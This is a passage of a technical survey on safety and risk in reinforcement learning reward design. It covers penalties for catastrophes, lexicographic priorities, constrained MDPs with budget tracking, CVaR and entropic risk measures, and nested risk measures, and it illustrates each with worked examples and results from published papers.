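A large penalty does work in a finite environment that the designer knows fully, provided that some policy never causes the catastrophe. Such an environment has a finite number of deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is optimal. Each either never causes the catastrophe or causes it with at least some probability p, the smallest non-zero probability among them. If returns without the penalty lie between G(min) and G(max), a safe policy earns at least G(min) and an unsafe one at most G(max) − pM. Every optimal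 policy is therefore safe when

M > (G(max) − G(min)) / p

With discounting, p must be a discounted probability, which shrinks as the catastrophe moves further into the future.

With grit on the icy ramp, the delivery robot has a one in 200 chance of crashing there. Returns lie between 0 and 10, so any crash penalty above 2,000 is enough to keep the robot off the ramp. Comparing the two routes directly gives a lower threshold. With a penalty of M, the ramp is worth 9.95 − M/200 and the corridor is worth 9, so any penalty above 190 is enough. If better grit cuts the risk to one in a million, the penalty has to be almost a million. The required penalty grows as the ramp gets safer, so a designer who doesn't know the risk can't tell how large to make it.

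Even with a sufficient penalty, the reward can rank imperfect policies wrongly. With M = 2,000, a robot that waits at the depot forever never crashes and has an expected return of 0. A robot that takes the gritted ramp once in 1,000 runs and the corridor otherwise crashes once in 200,000 runs and has an expected return of about 8.99. A designer who bans crashes absolutely prefers the first robot, but the reward ranks the second higher. Raising M doesn't help, because a robot that takes the ramp rarely enough will still have a higher expected return than the one that waits.

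Several papers work out how large a penalty must be to make optimal policies safe. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that with a penalty above a finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and also solves the constrained problem. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time before a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) finds a sufficient penalty by comparing the worst return from staying safe forever with the best return from an action that makes failure unavoidable. Suppose normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and a failed agent receives a penalty of C at every later step. If failure follows the fatal action within 10 steps, any C above 0.11 is enough. If it can take 1,000 steps, C must be above about 23,000.

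Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, cover environments where some risk is unavoidable, and call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending. Their penalty is the range of rewards per step multiplied by D and divided by C, where D is the longest expected time to the end of a run and C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. Like the bound above, this formula divides a range of returns by a probability. They also claim that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy whatever the task rewards are. That can't be right in general, because the agent needs no penalty if the safe route is also the most rewarding one.

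The two quantities are hard to measure, so the agent built by Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, and updates the penalty as it learns. They present this as support for the reward hypothesis, since the agent needs only a better reward, not a separate constraint. But the agent improves its estimate partly by entering unsafe states. In their test on a small grid with lava, low penalties led to more failures and high ones slowed learning.

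### Utilities in order of priority

An infinite penalty would leave no gap, but it treats all risks of the penalized outcome as equally bad. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has infinite disutility, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may pick any of them.

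Hausner's 1954 theorem gives a better way to write such priorities. Suppose a designer's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity. Then each outcome has a list of utilities, and the designer prefers the lottery whose expected list is larger at the first entry where the two lists differ. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter that differs. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

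Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues find a simple condition under which it needs two. Under their Safety First axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of one particular catastrophic outcome is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. Continuity then fails, because a gamble between a quick delivery and the catastrophe is worse than a slow delivery if it carries any risk and better if it carries none, so no probability makes the two options equally good.

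If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe has (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of catastrophe. For the doctor, the first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third medicine is best. For the robot, the corridor has (0, 9) and the gritted ramp has (−0.005, 9.95), so the corridor is better however much a quick delivery is worth.

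### Rewards with two entries

To apply this to sequences of steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the condition that a shared past doesn't change preferences about the future. The utility of a run is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where e is the next event and τ is what follows it. This looks like the ordinary discounted return, but r(e) and u(τ) are lists, and Γ(e) is a matrix instead of a single discount factor. With one catastrophic outcome, an event that doesn't end the run has a reward of (0, r) and the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (r, γ). Written out, the two entries are

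- safety: u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)
- task: u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r + γu₂(τ)

The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so a reward counts only if no catastrophe follows. Suppose a robot earns 5 for collecting a parcel, then has a 90 per cent chance of a delivery worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With γ = 1, the second part of the run has utility (−0.1, 9), and the whole run has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). This is correct, since the robot has a 90 per cent chance of earning 15. The 1 in the top left of the matrix means the safety entry isn't discounted, so a catastrophe 1,000 steps away counts as much as one at the next step.

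In the worked example, an agent has four steps on a small grid. Each move off a green, red or blue square carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the chance of staying safe is 90 per cent after one such move and 81 per cent after two. If the agent starts on green, it goes left because that way is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. If it starts on red, the risk is the same on both sides, so it goes right for the higher reward. The agent has to keep track of both the chance of safety and the reward, because neither is enough on its own to make both choices.

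Shakerinava and colleagues prove that even without continuity, a finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, just like an ordinary MDP. A constrained MDP may have no such policy, which they argue is because limits on average cost violate independence, while lexicographic preferences satisfy it. Their proof assumes that every entry is discounted, which isn't true of the safety entry above. A fixed time limit, like the four steps in the grid, avoids the problem if the state includes the time left.

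They also compare three ways to handle a short cut through a dangerous area. A penalty or a constraint that allows some danger can make the agent take the short cut, while a lexicographic objective or a constraint that allows no danger makes it go around. If every path crosses the dangerous area, no path satisfies the constraint that allows no danger, but the lexicographic agent takes the path with the least danger.

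### When every action carries some risk

A strict priority on safety can make the task irrelevant. Suppose the robot has a one in a million chance of catastrophe if it uses the corridor and a 0.9 in a million chance if it stays at the depot. The lexicographic robot stays at the depot forever, however many parcels are waiting. The task affects its choice only when two risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens in the real world. Even in a simulation where risks are exactly equal, a learning agent's estimates of them will differ slightly, so random error determines what it does.

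The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every view with absolute priorities has trouble handling risk. Nearly every action is forbidden if any risk of breaking the rule is forbidden, but the rule almost never applies if it covers only certain violations. The remaining option is to ignore risks below some threshold. Huemer's example is the rule never to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that requires certainty of guilt can't convict anyone, but a court that requires less will, over many trials, almost certainly punish someone innocent.

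Thresholds lead to a further paradox. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a robot can run two errands, each with an independent 0.6 per cent risk. The robot may run either errand but not both, because together they have a risk of about 1.2 per cent. In reinforcement learning, a designer can avoid part of this problem by applying the threshold to everything a policy does in a run. But the designer then has to decide what counts as one run. If a company has 1,000 robots, each with an independent 0.1 per cent risk, every robot meets the threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent.

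In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach replies that absolute priorities can give acceptable guidance in risky situations. His proposal, as Smith describes it, combines lists of utilities with permission to ignore negligible risks. Smith warns that ignoring small probabilities could make the whole framework fail. For example, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe can be divided into a million different ways it could happen, each with a probability of one in 10 million, and an agent that ignores each of these ignores the entire risk.

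Smith suggests judging which risks are negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This may suit moral judgement better than engineering. A learning agent can estimate probabilities by counting how often things happen, but it can't learn what is normal from counting alone.

### Slack and thresholds in algorithms

Engineers have made similar compromises. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives an algorithm that optimises one objective at a time. It finds the best achievable value for the first objective, keeps every action whose value is within a small slack of that best, and optimises the second objective using only those actions. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both this method and the main alternative, which keeps every action whose value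 reaches a fixed threshold.

Slack lets the agent pursue the task again, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose the slack is 0.001 and the robot has three options:

| Option | Chance of safety | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | 1 |
| B | 0.9993 | 2 |
| C | 0.9987 | 3 |

B is close enough to A in safety that the robot prefers B for its higher reward, and it prefers C to B for the same reason. But C is 0.0012 less safe than A, which is too large a gap to ignore, so the robot prefers A to C. When all three are available, it chooses B. Without A, it chooses C, even though it wasn't going to choose A.

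Slack can also add up across decisions, because an action's safety value usually assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent instead gives up a 0.001 chance of staying safe at each of 100 decisions, its overall chance of staying safe may fall by as much as 0.1.

A threshold avoids the circular preferences but gives no value to extra safety above it. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot would choose a safety level of 0.991 over 0.9999 for any gain in reward, however small. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which uses priorities to make agents follow norms, the agent takes the safest action if none reaches the threshold. According to the paper, the choice of threshold may be "somewhat arbitrary". *LPPG-RL* (2025) notes that earlier methods needed thresholds that matched the scale of the rewards, and that setting them takes prior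 knowledge and repeated tuning.

These compromises bring back the constrained problem. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a series of lexicographic problems with slack. A designer who tolerates a fixed probability of catastrophe is also limiting an average, because that probability is the average of a cost that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. This limit violates independence, as other limits on averages do.

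### Limits on every run

Hard limits can also apply to ordinary costs, such as scuffed floors or used fuel, that are acceptable in small amounts. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) compares the main types of limit. The last column applies each type to the robot that can drive fast at a cost of 1 or safely at a cost of 0, with a limit of 0.3.

| Type of limit | Requirement | What the robot may do |
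|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The average total cost is within the limit | Drive fast in 30 per cent of runs |
| Chance | The total cost exceeds the limit with probability at most δ | With δ = 0.1, drive fast in 10 per cent of runs |
| Almost-sure | The total cost is within the limit with probability 1 | Never drive fast |

Each type also has an "anytime" version, which applies to the running total at every step. The difference matters when the agent can recover a cost. A robot that uses 120 per cent of a battery charge and regains 40 per cent at a charging point has a net use of 80 per cent, which can satisfy a limit on the final total even though the battery may have gone flat on the way. A per-step limit restricts only the cost of each step, so if each step may cost up to 0.3, a run of 100 steps may cost 30.

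Except for those with expectation limits, these problems are NP-hard to solve exactly, even when the agent may randomise. McMahan shows that relaxing the budget slightly makes them tractable when the environment is known and the costs aren't too large. His algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds the budget by at most ε. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides how much of the budget to assign to each possible next state. The algorithm rounds these budgets to keep the number it must consider manageable.

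For an almost-sure limit on costs that come in whole units, this relaxation has no effect if the allowed excess is less than one unit. If a robot may bump into walls at most three times, for example, allowing it less than one extra bump still limits it to three. The relaxation matters more for chance limits, because the algorithm also lets the probability of a violation exceed δ by as much as ε. A designer who wants a probability of one in a million needs an ε at least that small. With one constraint, the bound on the running time grows with 1/ε³, which is then at least 10¹⁸. With two constraints it grows with 1/ε⁶, and if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even the relaxed version is NP-hard.

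### Tracking the remaining budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns an almost-sure limit into an ordinary learning problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. If z is the remaining budget and the next step has cost c, the new budget is z − c, or (z − c)/γ if later costs are discounted by γ. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0, and an infinite penalty at every step once z is negative.

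For example, suppose a robot may do at most 1 unit of damage per run, and a fast trip down a hallway does 0.4. After two fast trips it can do only 0.2 more, so it has to drive safely from then on. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit has a finite expected value, it stays within the limit with probability 1 and is the best policy that does.

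*The Weakest Link* (2026) uses the same approach to train a language model on the reasoning of another, with a limit on a cost averaged over the answer so far. If no policy can stay within the limit, every policy has a value of minus infinity, and the guarantee no longer holds because it requires a finite value. The paper suggests setting the limit high enough to cover most of the correct answers from a model trained by imitation. This ensures that some answers stay within the limit, but a policy must produce only such answers to meet the limit with probability 1, and a model that samples its words at random gives some probability to many answers that exceed it.

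Learning algorithms can't use infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a finite number n and prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. For any fixed n, though, the penalty is finite, so the agent may still accept a small enough risk of incurring it. On a double-pendulum balancing task with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget. At 10,000 and 100,000, the number rose again, probably because such large values disrupted training when normal costs were between 0 and 1.

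With a moderate n, the method did well. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms that tracked the budget stayed within it in every test run, while the versions that used a multiplier on average cost sometimes exceeded it. Tests can't establish safety with probability 1, which is how the paper describes this result, because even 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6 per cent. On a harder navigation task with a budget of 20, a few runs exceeded the limit.

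Tracking the budget also lets one policy handle limits of different sizes. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent with random budgets between 5 and 100, and it could work with budgets of 40 or 80 without retraining. But the method doesn't prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds another variable to the state.

### Limiting the expected excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also track the running cost, but they limit the expected excess. If X is the cost of a run and b is the budget, the excess is X − b when X is over the budget and 0 otherwise. A run under budget therefore can't make up for one over budget, as it can under a limit on average cost. Since the excess is never negative, its average can be zero only if the cost stays within the budget with probability 1, so a limit of zero is the same almost-sure limit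 as before. Their agent approaches it with a multiplier that changes during training instead of a fixed penalty. They allow a small positive expected excess, partly because the multiplier could otherwise never come down.

The table shows results for several versions tested on CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, with a budget of 25. Each result is an average from five training runs with 1,000 test runs each. "Random budgets" means the agent trained with a different starting budget in each run.

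| Limit on | Training budgets | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

All four versions keep the average cost below 25, so all would pass the standard test. But with random budgets, limiting the excess left about a quarter as many runs over budget and reduced the expected excess from about 7.6 to 0.6, while lowering the return by only 2 per cent. With a fixed budget, the violations almost disappeared, but the return was 18 per cent lower than with a limit on average cost.

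The method can also give each type of harm its own budget. On CarGoal2, where the agent must avoid hazards and fragile vases, one set of three separate budgets gave a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, compared with a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 for a single budget.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires have not yet proved that their algorithm finds the best permitted policy. Their safest version still went over budget in about 35 of 5,000 test runs. That failure rate may be acceptable when the harm is a scuffed floor, but not when it is a catastrophe.

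## Caution about bad outcomes

Some designers will let the robot take risks but want bad outcomes to count for more than they would in a plain average. This differs from both a limit on average cost and an outright ban.

Sometimes a larger penalty is enough, as it was for the delivery robot on the icy ramp, but designers often set the penalty too low. In 2023 Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for self-driving cars. They found, according to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of these rewards.

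A larger penalty doesn't help when the caution is about the total reward. Skalse and Abate describe preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. If those totals build up from many small rewards, there is no single bad event to penalise.

### Curved utilities and risk measures

A designer can model this preference by applying a concave function, one that flattens as its input grows, to the return. With the square root, a sure 5 is worth 2.24 and an even chance of 11 or 0 is worth 1.66. The designer still maximises an average, but of √G instead of G, so the preference satisfies all four classical axioms, including independence.

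The other way is to score the whole distribution of returns with a risk measure, such as variance or conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at the 5 per cent level is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of runs.

Risk measures like these can violate independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to hold when both are mixed with the same third lottery. One example uses CVaR at the 50 per cent level to compare a sure return of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3.

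| Options | CVaR of the sure 1 | CVaR of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 1 | 0 |
| Each mixed equally with a sure 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each mixed equally with a sure 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The sure 1 is preferred at first. Mixing each option with a sure 0 produces a tie, because the worst half of each then consists entirely of zeros. Mixing each with a sure 3 instead reverses the preference, because the gamble then gives 0 only a quarter of the time, so its worst half also includes some threes.

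### Only affine transformations

A curved utility respects independence, but it cannot always be built into the reward. Suppose a designer has a reward R₁ with return G₁ and wants a second reward R₂ whose return is √G₁. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if both returns use the same fixed discount factor γ and γ is at least 0.5. Under these conditions, if two rewards put all trajectories in the same order, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constant a and some positive b. This affine relation only rescales and shifts the return, so it leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. The theorem rules out the standard cautious utilities in economics, which are exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or based on powers.

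An example with γ = 0.5 shows why. Suppose three actions earn 0, 1 and 4. Earning 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Earning 4 at the second step and 0 at every other step also gives 2. R₂ must preserve this tie, so if it still gives 0 for the first action, it must give four times as much for the third action as for the second. But the square root requires only twice as much, because earning 4 at every step gives a return of 8, and √8 is twice √2.

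The general argument uses many such ties. When γ is at least 0.5, every number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of different powers of γ, much like a binary expansion. An agent can therefore match the return from repeating any action with an intermediate reward by taking the best action at some steps and the worst action at the rest. Each tie fixes one reward in R₂, and together they make R₂ an affine function of R₁.

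Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but the theorem fails for some small values. With γ = 0.2, the rewards 0, 0.4 and 1 rank all trajectories in the same order as the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, though neither set is an affine function of the other. With either set, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better, because all later rewards together add at most a quarter of what a reward of 1 adds at that step. Engineers rarely use discount factors this low.

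Under the square-root utility, the right choice can depend on past earnings, which a Markov reward ignores. An agent that has earned nothing prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. If it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, which gives an average utility of 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the sure 5.

The theorem compares all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If the environment is a tree, where only one path leads to each state and runs end at the tips, the state reveals the whole past. The designer can then choose rewards that add up to any function of the original return. For example, in a single choice between a certain 900,000 dollars and an even chance of 2 million, the designer can make the agent choose the certain prize by giving the larger prize less than twice the reward of the smaller one. But the designer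 must know the structure of the environment, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

### The exponential exception

One curved utility does satisfy all five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, which seems to contradict the affine-only theorem. Let G be an undiscounted return, and let the designer's utility be

u(G) = 1 − exp(−αG)

where a larger α means more caution. If the agent receives a reward r and then a further return G, the utility is

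u(r + G) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr) · u(G)

This has the same form as a discounted return. The new reward is 1 − exp(−αr), and the discount factor for that transition is exp(−αr), which is at most 1 if r is not negative. The two theorems are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the same fixed discount for both returns, while Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between transitions.

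For example, let α be ln 2, or about 0.69, so that exp(−α) is one half. A reward of 1 then becomes a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Three rewards of 1 in a row are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, which equals u(3). A sure return of 1 is worth 0.5 and beats an even chance of 0 or 3, which is worth about 0.44.

An agent with exponential utility can ignore its past earnings when choosing between gambles, because those earnings scale all future differences in utility by the same factor. Most people, however, are less cautious with a million dollars in the bank than with ten.

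A negative reward gives a discount factor above 1, which Bowling and colleagues don't allow but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness condition does. The formula is no longer recursive if the original return is discounted, because the later part of the run then contributes exp(−αγG), the utility of a less cautious designer, instead of exp(−αG).

### Variance, and what memory can fix

Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses 1 only after the coin gives 0, its return is always 1, with a variance of 0. A designer who scores policies by their mean minus λ times their variance gives the first policy 1.5 − 0.25λ and the second 1, so the second policy scores higher when λ is above 2.

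This caution is odd because compensating leaves the agent worse off than always taking 1 when the coin pays 1, and no better off when it pays 0. A policy that does worse than another in some cases and better in none never gets a better CVaR.

Compensating also requires the agent to remember the coin. A defender of the reward hypothesis could propose adding the coin's result to the state and rewarding only a total of 1. Compensating is then optimal, but the reward still doesn't reproduce the designer's ranking of policies. At λ = 2, both policies score 1. If the agent first tosses a second coin to choose between them, its return is 1 three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise. The mean is 1.25 and the variance 0.1875, so the mixture scores only 0.875, whereas under any reward, with or without memory, a mixture of two tied policies ties with both.

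Memory can still help to find the best policy. For any policy, the average of (G − m)² is smallest when m is the policy's mean, and it then equals the variance. The designer can therefore look for the target m and the policy that together give the highest average of

G − λ(G − m)²

For each m, this is an ordinary expected utility, which the agent can maximise if the state includes a running total. With λ = 4, the best policy for a target of 1.5 is always taking 1, which scores 0.5. The best policy for a target of 1 is compensating, which scores 1, so the search selects compensating.

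The right target depends on the environment, as does the multiplier for a cost budget. If the coin gave a reward of 10 or 11, an agent with a target of 1 would always take 0, because 0 is closer to 1 than either reward is.

The search can also take a lot of computation. In 2011 Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean return under a limit on variance is NP-hard. One difficulty is the number of possible total rewards. If an agent can accept or refuse a reward of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, there are more than a billion possible totals after 30 steps.

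### Turning CVaR into a target

CVaR allows a similar search. At level τ, it equals the highest value, over all targets b, of

b − (1/τ) · E[max(0, b − G)]

where E stands for the average over runs. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below b, which is again an expected utility. This mirrors the limit on expected excess cost that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the method in 2011, together with a running total that Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock.

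The stock starts at −b, where b is the target. After each reward r, a stock of c becomes (c + r)/γ. Suppose b is 2, γ is 0.9 and the first reward is 1.1. The agent is now 0.9 short of the target. The next reward will be multiplied by 0.9, so the agent needs a reward of 1 to make up the difference, and the stock is therefore −1.

Given the target and the stock, the ordinary reward γ·min(0, c′) − min(0, c) is enough, where c is the stock before the step and c′ the stock after it. In the example, this gives 1.1, the same as the original reward. Once the agent has reached the target, further gains add no reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid of targets can come arbitrarily close to the best possible CVaR, though the range the grid must cover depends on the problem.

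The researchers tested the method with an agent that learns the whole distribution of returns for each state, stock and action. In a small grid, one exit was safe and another gave a higher average reward but lay behind cells with random penalties. The same trained agent chose the safe exit when they set τ low, and the risky one more often as they raised τ. In some runs it got no reward, a bad result at any level of caution. Errors in its estimates had made every action look equally good, so it moved at random while the shortfall grew.

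The stock strongly affected behaviour in a test of the opposite attitude, in which the agent maximised the average of its best cases. On the riskiest path, three coin tosses each paid 1.5 or nothing, so an agent that stuck to it would earn nothing one time in eight. The trained agent reached the top return about as often as that path allows, but earned nothing in only about 3 per cent of runs, because it stopped pursuing the top return once a losing toss had put it out of reach.

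The agent could also aim for a particular return. In the video game Pong, it averaged a discounted score of 1.90 when the target was 2, and −3.97 when the target was −4, which required letting its opponent score. When the target was 4, it averaged only 2.26. The researchers had to cut games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because with γ = 0.997 a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only 0.32.

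### What dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working out the best action at the last step, then the best action at the step before, given what will follow, and so on back to the start. Many learning algorithms approximate this procedure. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 result that, for runs of limited length without discounting, dynamic programming can optimise only affine and exponential utilities if the agent remembers just the current state.

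With the stock added, it can optimise many more objectives, provided they meet two conditions. The first is a weak form of independence. If one lottery is at least as good as another in every possible situation, it must remain at least as good when the situation is random. The second is that multiplying all returns by γ must not change which of two lotteries is better. Endless runs with discounting need a further condition. It is enough that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the score by at most a proportional amount.

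| Objective | Limited runs, no discounting | Limited runs, discounting | Endless runs, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, shortfall below a target, or distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a target, or squared distance from it | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Maximising the probability of exceeding a target can fail when a run has no time limit. Suppose that at each step the agent can either wait or collect a reward of 1, which ends the run, and the designer wants to maximise the probability of a return above 0. Waiting one step and then collecting is as good as collecting now, since a discounted reward is still above 0. The same is true at the next step, so a policy that always waits looks optimal at every step but never earns anything. Maximising the expected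 discounted return instead would favour collecting now.

The reversal after mixing with a sure 3 shows that CVaR fails the first condition, so dynamic programming can't optimise it directly. The search over targets avoids this problem by replacing CVaR with a series of expected utilities.

Dynamic programming with a stock can also optimise slightly more objectives than a reward can express. Suppose a policy scores 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so that any risk of a negative return is equally unacceptable. Dynamic programming can optimise this score in runs of limited length without discounting. But Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward is equivalent to this objective, even one that depends on the stock, because the objective is not an expected utility.

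### Entropic risk as an approximation

Tracking the total can make a problem too large to solve, so researchers also look for good policies that need no memory of it. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use the entropic risk measure

−(1/α) · log E[exp(−αG)]

This converts the average exponential utility back into units of return. With α = ln 2, an even chance of 0 or 3 has an entropic value of 0.83, so it is as good as a certain return of 0.83. Although it is called a risk measure, it satisfies the independence axiom, because it ranks lotteries exactly as exponential utility does.

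Its weakness is that α is hard to interpret. A shopkeeper can say that profits should rarely fall below 1,000 dollars, but not that α should be 0.3. Marthe and colleagues use a bound that connects the two:

P(G ≤ T) ≤ exp(αT) · E[exp(−αG)]

The bound holds because exp(α(T − G)) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever G is at most T. A policy with a good entropic value therefore has a low upper bound on the probability that its return G is at most T. A related bound applies to CVaR.

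Their algorithm finds the best policy for every α in a range, rather than for one chosen α. This is feasible because the best policy changes at only a finite number of values of α. In randomly generated problems, each change almost always affects a single action in one state at one time step. The designer can then compute the measure they care about for each of these policies and pick the best.

### Nested risk measures

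Another approach applies the risk measure at every step. The agent values a state by its immediate reward plus a risk measure, such as CVaR, of the next state's value. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, explain that these nested measures are appealing because they are time consistent. If two plans give the same reward now and one is at least as good from the next step onwards whatever happens, it must also be at least as good today. The best policy can then depend only on the current state and time step.

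Mean minus variance lacks this property. An agent may plan to compensate for the coin flip, but once the coin has landed, no uncertainty is left. If the agent reevaluates its options then, it abandons the plan and takes 1 whichever way the coin landed.

However, optimising a nested measure doesn't optimise the original measure applied to the total return. Suppose an agent earns 4 unless two fair coins both land badly, in which case it earns 0. The chance of 0 is one in four, so the worst half of runs averages 2, which is the CVaR at the 50 per cent level. If the coins are flipped one after the other, the nested measure applies CVaR at each flip. After a bad first coin, the worst half of the possible returns averages 0, and after a good one it averages 4. The worst half of those two values is 0, so an agent using the nested measure would prefer a sure 1 to this gamble, although the gamble's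 CVaR is twice as high.

If both coins landed at the same time, the nested value would be 2, even though the distribution of returns would be the same. The nested value therefore depends on when the agent learns the result as well as on what it earns. With ten coins in a row, the nested measure at the 50 per cent level counts only the worst of 1,024 possible sequences, which is probably much more cautious than a designer who asked for "the worst half" intended.

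Nested measures are also hard to estimate from experience. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a version that draws a few possible next states and takes the worst of them. With two draws, a 1 per cent risk counts as 1.99 per cent. The agent can estimate this version without bias from small samples. They also bound how much worse the agent does while learning than the best policy would, but with two draws the bound doubles with every step added to the run, which multiplies it by more than 500,000 over 20 steps.

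Marthe and colleagues compared these approaches on a simulated shop that held at most ten units of stock and reordered over ten periods of random demand. For each policy, the table shows how many runs in a million would earn no more than a given fraction of the best average profit.

| Policy | A quarter of the best average | A third | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average profit | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
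| Best of the entropic policies | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| Best policy with a running total | 0.6 | 8.2 | 785 |

The algorithm found 20 entropic policies. At the lowest threshold, the best of them failed about a ninth as often as the policy that ignored risk. The nested policy did worse than the policy that ignored risk at every threshold and never earned more than half of the best average. Remembering past profits cut failures at the lowest threshold to about a twentieth of the best entropic policy's.

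The pattern was similar for CVaR, with smaller differences. At the 5 per cent level, the best entropic policy scored 32.5, the policy with the highest average profit 31.5 and the nested policy 30.0. A designer who wanted to improve the worst 5 per cent of runs would therefore have done better to maximize average profit than to use nested CVaR. These calculations assume that the probabilities of different levels of demand are known.

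### When the odds are unknown

Designers may also be cautious because they don't know the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats this uncertainty separately from chance within a run. It computes a policy's expected return under each possible set of transition probabilities, then applies a risk measure to the distribution of those expected returns.

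Dynamic programming can fail here even when the objective is a plain average. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it leaves its starting state, and at each step it stays with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5, its average return is about 1.39. The backward calculation uses the average chance of staying, one half, and gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.39, or about 1.35. This is too low because staying for one step is evidence that the chance of staying is high.

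Benyamine and colleagues consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never fall when every return rises. They prove that if the unknown probabilities stay fixed during a run, dynamic programming over the original states works for only two of these measures, the worst case and the best case. If the probabilities are redrawn at every step, it also works for the average. It fails in both settings for CVaR and the entropic measure, although it works for the entropic measure when the probabilities are known and returns are undiscounted. A designer who wants moderate caution about unknown probabilities therefore has to give the agent some memory, use a nested measure or search for good policies in another way.

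## What a ranking of trajectories leaves out

A preference over trajectories can depend on a whole run, which a Markov reward often can't. But a designer may also care about how likely outcomes are, how behaviour varies between runs, what the agent could have done, or effects that the trajectory doesn't record.

### A ranking without odds

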